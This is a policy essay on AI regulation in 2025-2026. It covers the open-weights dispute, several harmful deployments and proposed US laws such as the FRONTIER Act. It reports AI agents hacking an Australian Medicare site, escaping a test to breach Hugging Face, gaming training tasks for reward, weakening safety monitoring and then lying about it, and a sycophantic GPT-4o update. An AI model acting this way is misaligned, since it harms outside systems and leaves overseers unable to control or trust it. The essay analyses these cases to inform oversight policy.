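Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, which alarmed officials in Washington, and reports soon followed that they were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 21 July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could impose sanctions on foreign developers that distilled American models, a practice he called theft.

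The industry replied three days later with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as joint leaders of the effort, while Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating it. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined, which Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*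 (2026) gives as one sign of the company's growing isolation.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified copies are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent researchers can find and fix more flaws than one company can. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, and want laws against its unlawful uses instead of broad restrictions.

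On 27 July Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. A ban on their use by American businesses would not make anyone safer, in his view, because the people who might misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
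- The government should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei disagreed with the signatories' view that wide access to models helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more, and he wanted tests to settle the question.

Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, disputes that Anthropic's position on open-weight models is neutral and argues that the company wants to ban everything that makes them good. He regards distillation as a form of learning, much like Anthropic's training of its own models on other people's writing. He also doubts that Moonshot could have distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 in the short time Fable 5 had been available. He expects open models to become basic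 infrastructure, as the Linux operating system did, so restrictions would leave the world building on foreign models.

The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The signatories made a similar argument in July, that restricting one kind of model takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules. The comparison is partly fair, but Anthropic could still monitor and withdraw Fable 5, which Moonshot cannot do with downloaded copies of Kimi K3.

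Both sides also had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which open ones undercut. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Some signatories, such as the coding firm Replit, build products on other companies' models. Replit's president told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

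Neither side wants a ban, and both accept some action against unlawful distillation. They disagree mainly about when evidence of harm should be required. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants a test before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm can be reasonable for a hosted model, but if the weights are open, it might be too late to withdraw them once the harm is clear. But governments or large companies could use a mandatory test to keep out competitors, and Amodei admits that the test would have to be global, with China's agreement, to be effective.

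### Openness as a remedy for concentrated power

If the danger is that no one can overrule a few powerful companies, one answer is to keep them from controlling the technology. The letter's signatories argue that closed models put critical technology in the hands of a few providers, each a single point of failure. With open weights, customers can leave a provider, researchers can examine the model, and no company can cut off their access.

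An incident that same month supports part of this argument. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems by an AI agent, the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, using AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. A provider's safeguards can therefore block a defender in an emergency, but the provider could also solve that problem by giving verified responders special access, as Commey suggests.

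In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, but he objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. Anthropic had adopted a policy that could secretly degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, and reversed it after criticism. Konwinski saw a deeper problem in that the company's leaders "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

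Open weights only partly weaken this kind of control. They limit how long a leading company can be the only one with a given capability, currently to about half a year. That constrains a company that wants to exploit its lead, unless AI progress becomes so fast that half a year is decisive. Open weights do much less to reduce a company's advantage in computing power. A group with 64 chips can run Kimi K3, but a company with the equivalent of more than a million chips, such as OpenAI, can run far more copies of a model and train the next one.

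The case against open weights is that each download can create another actor whom nobody can overrule, because no government can find every copy. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a finished one, and that Chinese rules on public AI services give officials no power to recall copies abroad.

The danger of powerful models reaching more actors depends largely on whether defenders can keep up. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated. He replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. Both may be right about different defenders. A large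 software company can release one fix for all its customers, but each hospital still has to install it.

Publishing a model's weights spreads its use among thousands of people, but one company still decides for everyone that the model is safe to publish. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights. In that time, British and American government evaluators tested the model and found it significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). If they had found the opposite, they could have warned Moonshot but not stopped it from publishing.

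Konwinski's essay proposes a limited form of openness: a research commons in which universities, companies and governments would share computing power and give independent scientists access to the best models. More people could study them without every dangerous model being put on the internet. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would have less money than the largest companies. Its members would also have to agree on which of their own models were safe to publish, and on who could overrule them.

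## Cases in which one company's decision caused harm

Several AI deployments went wrong in 2025 and 2026 after a single company chose to make them. Some involved public products, and users noticed the problems within hours or days. Others involved AI agents working inside OpenAI, and the people affected either learned of the problems late or discovered the damage before OpenAI did.

### OpenAI's flattering update

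On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company launched it. The model had done well in tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

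That approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. People often like answers that agree with them, so a trial that measured approval was likely to miss the sycophancy that training on approval had helped to cause.

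ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people acted on such answers, so the size of the harm is unknown.

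OpenAI withdrew the update itself. By Sunday 27 April it had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those it wanted. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised that problems such as deception or a bad personality could block future launches even when the metrics were good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly dealt with malicious users.

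### Grok's antisemitic posts

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI gave Grok new instructions that encouraged it to be blunt, even if that offended "politically correct" people, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. There had been a warning sign two months earlier, when Grok kept raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed that incident on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to review such changes more carefully.

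On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. The company later apologised and said the faulty change had been live for 16 hours, during which Grok had echoed extremist posts by users. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission, but xAI had already reversed the change. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July.

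### Sexualised images of real people

In late 2025, X users discovered that they could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that this happened because the company chose to remove the necessary safeguards, or never build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The Washington Post reported, citing internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

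The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks of their services, including this kind of danger. None of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok because it was either part of X or a closely related system. A company that writes its own risk assessment can leave out its riskiest product, much as a developer that writes its own safety framework can choose lenient thresholds.

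Users made and shared at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Vergnolle cites. The research group AI Forensics examined images connected with 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The AI Forensics figures give a sense of what people used Grok for, but a picture of someone in a swimsuit is not necessarily illegal or made without consent.

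Governments reacted within weeks. The British regulator Ofcom asked X for an explanation in early January 2026, found the first answer unsatisfactory and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the network to paying subscribers. By 15 January it had also announced that Grok could no longer put real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the change covered Grok's public replies but not the separate Grok assistant on X. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make such images.

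X took about two weeks after the images began to spread widely to impose its first restriction, and about three weeks to act against the undressing itself. Reuters found that after these changes Grok still produced sexualised images of people, even when users told it the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still available on the platform.

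The legal outcome is still undecided. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that on 14 October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law and disclosed new restrictions on Grok. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom also narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. By then, X had fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. By 3 December the European Commission had not reached a decision either, although an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

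Two of the world's better-equipped regulators spent most of a year on a case in which, as Vergnolle observes, there was little doubt that the content was illegal. Their investigations may have had an effect, since X tightened its restrictions within days of Ofcom's announcement. But X had imposed its first restriction before then, and the bad publicity and the blocks in Asia came at about the same time, so nobody can isolate the investigations' effect. Ofcom's powers are also limited, because the Online Safety Act lets it judge how X handles illegal material but, as Ofcom explained in February, covers chatbots only in part.

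Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, so this is the clearest case in which one person could have stopped the harm early. French prosecutors suspect that he instead encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, but they have not proved it.

### Agents inside OpenAI

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and OpenAI was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.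 It then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The failed attempt could have been a warning, but OpenAI did not record the Medicare breach until its security team looked back through "billions" of test and training runs. Australia found out later still:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
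| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the flaw was real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office had been informed | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learned of the breach | 97 |

The known damage was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or had deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also told the public that nobody's personal information was believed to have been taken.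 However, Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems may have been affected. Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

The delay was itself dangerous because the flaw was still there in mid-September, and a criminal could have used the same route at any time in those three months. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before Australia did. Some of the delay was Australia's fault, since nobody opened the email for a day and a half and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after it arrived. But OpenAI had chosen to report a break-in by its own agent through an inbox meant for tips from the public.

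A more serious break-in followed in July. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack when they escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of the hosting site Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an internal model, was the main driver of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's own investigation suggests that training had encouraged this behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent assigned to recreate a program instead exploited a weakness to get into the original, copied the answer and earned full credit. An agent with that habit might well treat a locked government website as another obstacle, although nobody has established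 that this caused the Medicare breach.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the Hugging Face intrusion until a week later because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face had to defend itself, and Reuters reported that it had contained the breach, called the FBI and disclosed it publicly before OpenAI knew. According to CTech, OpenAI disputes parts of that account but has not said which.

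Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests, and the company acknowledged that it would have found the problem sooner if it had watched the test logs in real time. The weakness therefore does not seem to be limited to one careless company.

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. ABC News reported on two others, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so. The effects were modest, but the two cases matter because a company that relies on monitoring to catch misbehaving agents has few other ways to catch them if the agents can switch it off.

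### Rules on release and use behind closed doors

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model would not have protected Medicare or Hugging Face. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues more generally in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

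The concern predates these incidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the companies that build the most advanced future systems will use them internally before anyone else gets access. If that is right, outsiders will know least about a model when its developer also understands it least.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined American and European rules as they stood in 2025 and found three gaps. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases illustrate all of them:

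- The scope of a rule may be unclear, so that a company can treat internal systems as exempt. California, for instance, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.
- Companies assess a model at particular moments, but an internal system keeps changing. OpenAI's agents picked up bad habits during training, and an assessment from before that run would not have found them.
- Regulators depend on the company for information. Australia could not have asked about an agent it had never heard of.

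IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for developers and regulators, describes three legal frameworks that already require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on them. These requirements can make a company think about its monitoring before something goes wrong. But a periodic report to officials in California would not have alerted a health agency in Canberra.

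A duty to report incidents would be more useful, provided it covered the right ones. California's reporting rule would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach, since the agent did not kill or injure anyone and is not known to have deceived OpenAI. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Commission's AI Office, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns against taking this as proof that European law clearly requires such reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said at one of its events that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory reporting, government powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal deployments.

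The Medicare dates give a rough idea of what a reporting deadline could achieve. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting the incidents it covers. If OpenAI had had to notify Australia within 72 hours of recording the breach, Services Australia would have known by 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report what it hasn't noticed. Shortening that period would take a rule about monitoring and a way for officials to check that the monitoring works.

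Researchers sometimes need a model without safeguards, which is the strongest objection to strict rules on internal use. If a model refuses every request to write an attack, its developer cannot find out how good it is at attacking. For the same reason, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give government testers versions with few or no guardrails, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported. Banning such versions would make pre-deployment evaluations less informative. A better rule might require the developer to disconnect the model from the internet or monitor it closely while the safeguards are off.

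The objection fits the Hugging Face test, which was about hacking, much better than it fits the Medicare agent, which was supposed to look up figures on health spending. Such use does not seem exceptional either. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that companies have often used models internally without deploying safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*).

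### Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic faced a similar decision and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, although no law required it to. The model could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems and applications without human help. Anthropic shared it with 50 organisations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

The government became involved when Anthropic proposed adding another 70 organisations. The White House opposed this, partly for national security reasons and partly because it doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit distribution. The voluntary review that President Trump created in June did not settle that question.

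Mythos is evidence that a company can give up sales for safety, at least for a time. But Anthropic may have given up less than it seems. If the White House was right about the shortage of computing power, the company could not have served the whole market anyway, and news of a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. These points don't show that Anthropic was insincere, but they make Mythos a weak test of what it would do if restraint were very expensive.

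A company's restraint protects the public only if the company notices a danger and decides to act on it. Anthropic noticed that Mythos was dangerous and withheld it, but was slower to notice when its models got into outside systems during tests. Two months before withholding Mythos, Anthropic had also dropped its promise never to release a model without guaranteed precautions, so its policy gives only limited assurance about what it will decide next time.

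The White House officials who objected wanted to limit who received Mythos, but they also wanted enough computing power for the government's own use. A government that buys a model, or competes with others for access to it, may restrict the model for reasons unrelated to public safety. The organisations left waiting would have used Mythos to repair their software, so if attackers were close to having a comparable model, the delay could have made the public less safe.

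An article in Just Security, a publication on law and national security, cites Mythos as a reason for democratic governments to regulate firmly. It notes that officials could not enforce Anthropic's duties under the EU AI Act until August 2026. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, the European Commission would have had to wait four months to act, and in that time criminals could have used the model against thousands of unpatched systems. People disagree about whether wide release would have helped defenders more than attackers, and the results of such a release would have shown who was right.

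### How far the cases support the argument

In all the harmful cases, a company put a system to use and no outsider could have vetoed it beforehand. This supports the claim that outside checks are weak. The cases differ in how long the company took to respond:

| Case | Who acted first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | xAI | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | About 5 days until the old version was back |
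| Sexualised images | X, under pressure from several governments | About 2 weeks until only subscribers could make images, 3 until X barred revealing edits of real people |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | About a week until OpenAI knew |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI | Up to 54 days until it recorded the breach |

Five incidents are too few for statistics, but there is a plausible reason why the first two differ from the last. When a chatbot praises Hitler in public, thousands of people see it and complain, but an agent reading a government's files at 5 a.m. may go unnoticed unless the developer or the victim is looking. That makes the Brennan Center's point more pressing, since internal use lacks the many users who would notice and report a problem.

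The quick corrections also weaken part of the argument. If a company can undo a mistake in five days, a power to block every update in advance might do more harm than it prevents. Each of OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in a year would have had to wait for approval. But all the corrections to public products relied on the developer's control of the model. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version, it could have released a better one but not withdrawn the old one. The sexualised images partly illustrate this problem, because X could restrict Grok, but neither X nor the victims can find every copy that strangers have saved.

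It is also not clear that an outside body with a veto would have prevented these harms. An evaluator testing whether the model helped with weapons would have passed the GPT-4o update, and one that relied on OpenAI's tests would have missed the fault that OpenAI missed. By contrast, anybody with a photograph and a few minutes could have found the problem with Grok's image editing before launch, and a regulator would have had strong grounds to refuse permission. A body that approved only public releases would never have reviewed the Medicare agent. Of these cases, Grok's image editing best supports a veto over release, while the cases involving agents are better arguments for rules on monitoring and containment.

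The causes also differ. OpenAI misread its evidence about GPT-4o, so better tests would have helped. Most of the harm from the images fell on people who had never agreed to take part, and the company had less reason to prevent it than they did. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's error was to run agents without monitoring them closely enough, and nobody there appears to have wanted an agent to break in. A more cautious chief executive might have avoided that error, but so might an ordinary engineer with a better alarm.

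These cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears about failures that are visible, embarrassing or voluntarily disclosed. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in an incident much like the later attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Other hidden cases may exist, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

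The record of known incidents also leaves out decisions that didn't cause harm. Most model updates cause no scandal, and when a company quietly cancels a dangerous release, the news doesn't cover it. The number of known incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often a company's decisions go wrong, or to rank the companies. OpenAI has the longest list partly because it searched billions of runs and published what it found, while a rival that never looked would have nothing to report.

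The step from these harms to very large and irreversible ones remains an extrapolation. None of the incidents caused mass casualties or brought down critical infrastructure, and a disaster on that scale would have been hard to hide. Its absence is good evidence about the models companies have used so far but weaker evidence about their successors, because the agent that reached a Medicare statistics site was limited by its skill and by what was on the server, and OpenAI was not watching closely enough to stop it. A more capable agent that got into a hospital's or a power company's systems could do much more damage in 54 days. But it would still have to get in and, before the operators noticed, cause damage they could not contain. Nobody has yet seen an AI agent do all of that without a human attacker directing it.

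## Giving an outside body the power to stop a deployment

No outsider could have stopped xAI, X and OpenAI from deploying the systems that caused harm in 2025 and 2026. Proposed remedies in the United States range from a duty to publish information to a ban on deploying any model that has not gone through federal testing.

| Power | Example | What happens if a model looks too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
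| Disclosure | California's SB 53 | The public can read the developer's summary |
| Outside audit | Illinois's SB 315 | The auditor can recommend changes |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 | The developer must take the test but still makes the decision |
| Emergency order | The FRONTIER Act, a House bill | The commerce secretary can suspend the model for a limited time |
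| Prior approval | S. 2938, a Senate bill | The developer cannot deploy without going through federal testing |

Disclosure and audits protect the public only if a customer, journalist, court or official acts on what they reveal. Developers can decline the voluntary federal review. A mandatory test would remove that option, but a developer whose model did badly could still release it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to requiring prior approval. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part. Developers would also have to hand over material such as code and model weights on request. However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before deployment, and Congress would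 have to add one to create a true licence.

The value of a licence depends on how often the tests are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that two of every hundred new frontier models are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly fail 10% of safe ones. The licensing body would then block 1.6 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones. It would do more good than harm only if deploying a dangerous model did more than about six times as much harm as holding back a safe one. A model that could help start a pandemic easily meets that condition, but an update that makes a chatbot too flattering may not. This is a reason to require prior approval only for the most serious dangers.

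### Assessors inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, outsiders have been able to watch some of this work from inside the two companies with the most computing power after Google. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. They publish their own reports, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

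OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

None of these assessors can stop a deployment. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business. METR can only publish what it finds. That may still be useful. An assessor might have noticed the Medicare break-in sooner than OpenAI did if its scope had included the company's agent logs.

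Both arrangements are also voluntary. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that such commitments go only as far as the companies allow. They asked for compulsory, independent audits and for examinations before both internal and external deployment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside the companies as part of a government system. It points out that the Pentagon stations staff in weapons factories to oversee production rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire.

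### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would connect an assessor's finding to an official who can act on it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The bill applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Duties increase with the company's size, measured over the previous 36 months:

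| Tier | Revenue and spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Follow a published safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

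A new undersecretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks, whereas California largely leaves their content to developers. The undersecretary could raise the thresholds for size and computing power but could not lower them. This is a serious weakness, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is right, the bill, including its emergency powers, would not have covered that model.

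### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill sets the same scale of harm as California's SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
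- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk.

Most known harms from AI deployments fall outside this definition. The sexualised images that Grok produced seriously harmed many people, but they don't match any item on the list. The Medicare break-in was a cyberattack without human oversight, though its known damage was tiny. The bill's incident-reporting requirement would have been more useful there, because it covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, but an agent that breaks into a government website plausibly fits it. If so, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning what had happened, but it would not have had to tell Australia.

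### From an assessor's warning to an order

In the earlier example, a developer's tests show that its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If that developer is in the bill's top tier, it must employ an assessor licensed by the undersecretary, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation. The assessor may see unredacted records, question staff and examine internal use as well as public releases. It reports to the undersecretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer cannot ask for changes first.

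The assessor judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If they are not, the assessor recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the assessor has another seven to say whether the plan is adequate. The bill sets a fine for not answering, but none for answering and then ignoring the advice. Regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

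If the assessor decides that the failure poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use, but does not have to. The secretary can also act without a referral, including against smaller developers, which have no licensed assessor to make one.

The first order is provisional. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination and can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If everyone takes the maximum time, and the secretary acts as soon as the referral arrives, the process runs like this:

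| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | The secretary receives the referral and serves a provisional order |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 43 | Last day for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses after 45 days, unless a final order replaces it |
| 138 | A final order issued on day 48 lapses after 90 days, unless the secretary renews it |

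The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The secretary must lift an order once the developer has met the conditions stated in the order or the danger has passed.

At the hearing, the government must share the information it relied on and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is a modest standard, and the secretary who issued the order also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The developer can go to an outside judge only after the order is final, by challenging it in the federal district court in Washington. The court must move quickly, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can set the order aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful, but not merely because another response would have been wiser.

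An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels, rather than banning the model outright. For example, the secretary could let hospitals use a model on the developer's computers but forbid publication of its weights.

### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Because the current Congress is about to end, the revision will probably be most useful as a starting point for the next attempt to pass such a bill.

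Critics had asked for two large changes to the July version of the bill. ARI objected that it let the developer decide whether to release a high-risk model, when the developer has a strong incentive to do so. ARI credited the bill with letting the government halt a deployment afterwards, but also objected that its preemption of state law had no end date.

The criticism of the release decision is largely correct. An outside assessor reviews the developer's weighing of benefits and risks, but only the secretary can stop a deployment, and only over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore release a model that failed the assessor's ordinary test.

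### Rival bills

The other federal proposals differ from the FRONTIER Act on what would trigger a block, who would decide and what would happen to state law.

The Senate draft of September 2026 appears to give the broadest grounds for intervention. It would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, which the commerce secretary might oversee. An official could then act because a developer had been careless, without waiting for an emergency. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as mid-September.

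The AI Kill Switch Act would apply more narrowly, only in certain emergencies, and the Department of Homeland Security would decide, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The choice of department could matter because Commerce also promotes American industry and might hesitate to close down a leading product. Homeland Security has less reason to protect sales, but its officials might see threats more readily than benefits.

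The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for businesses that use AI. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but the organisations that signed ARI's letter want a federal minimum that states may exceed.

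In its comments on the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

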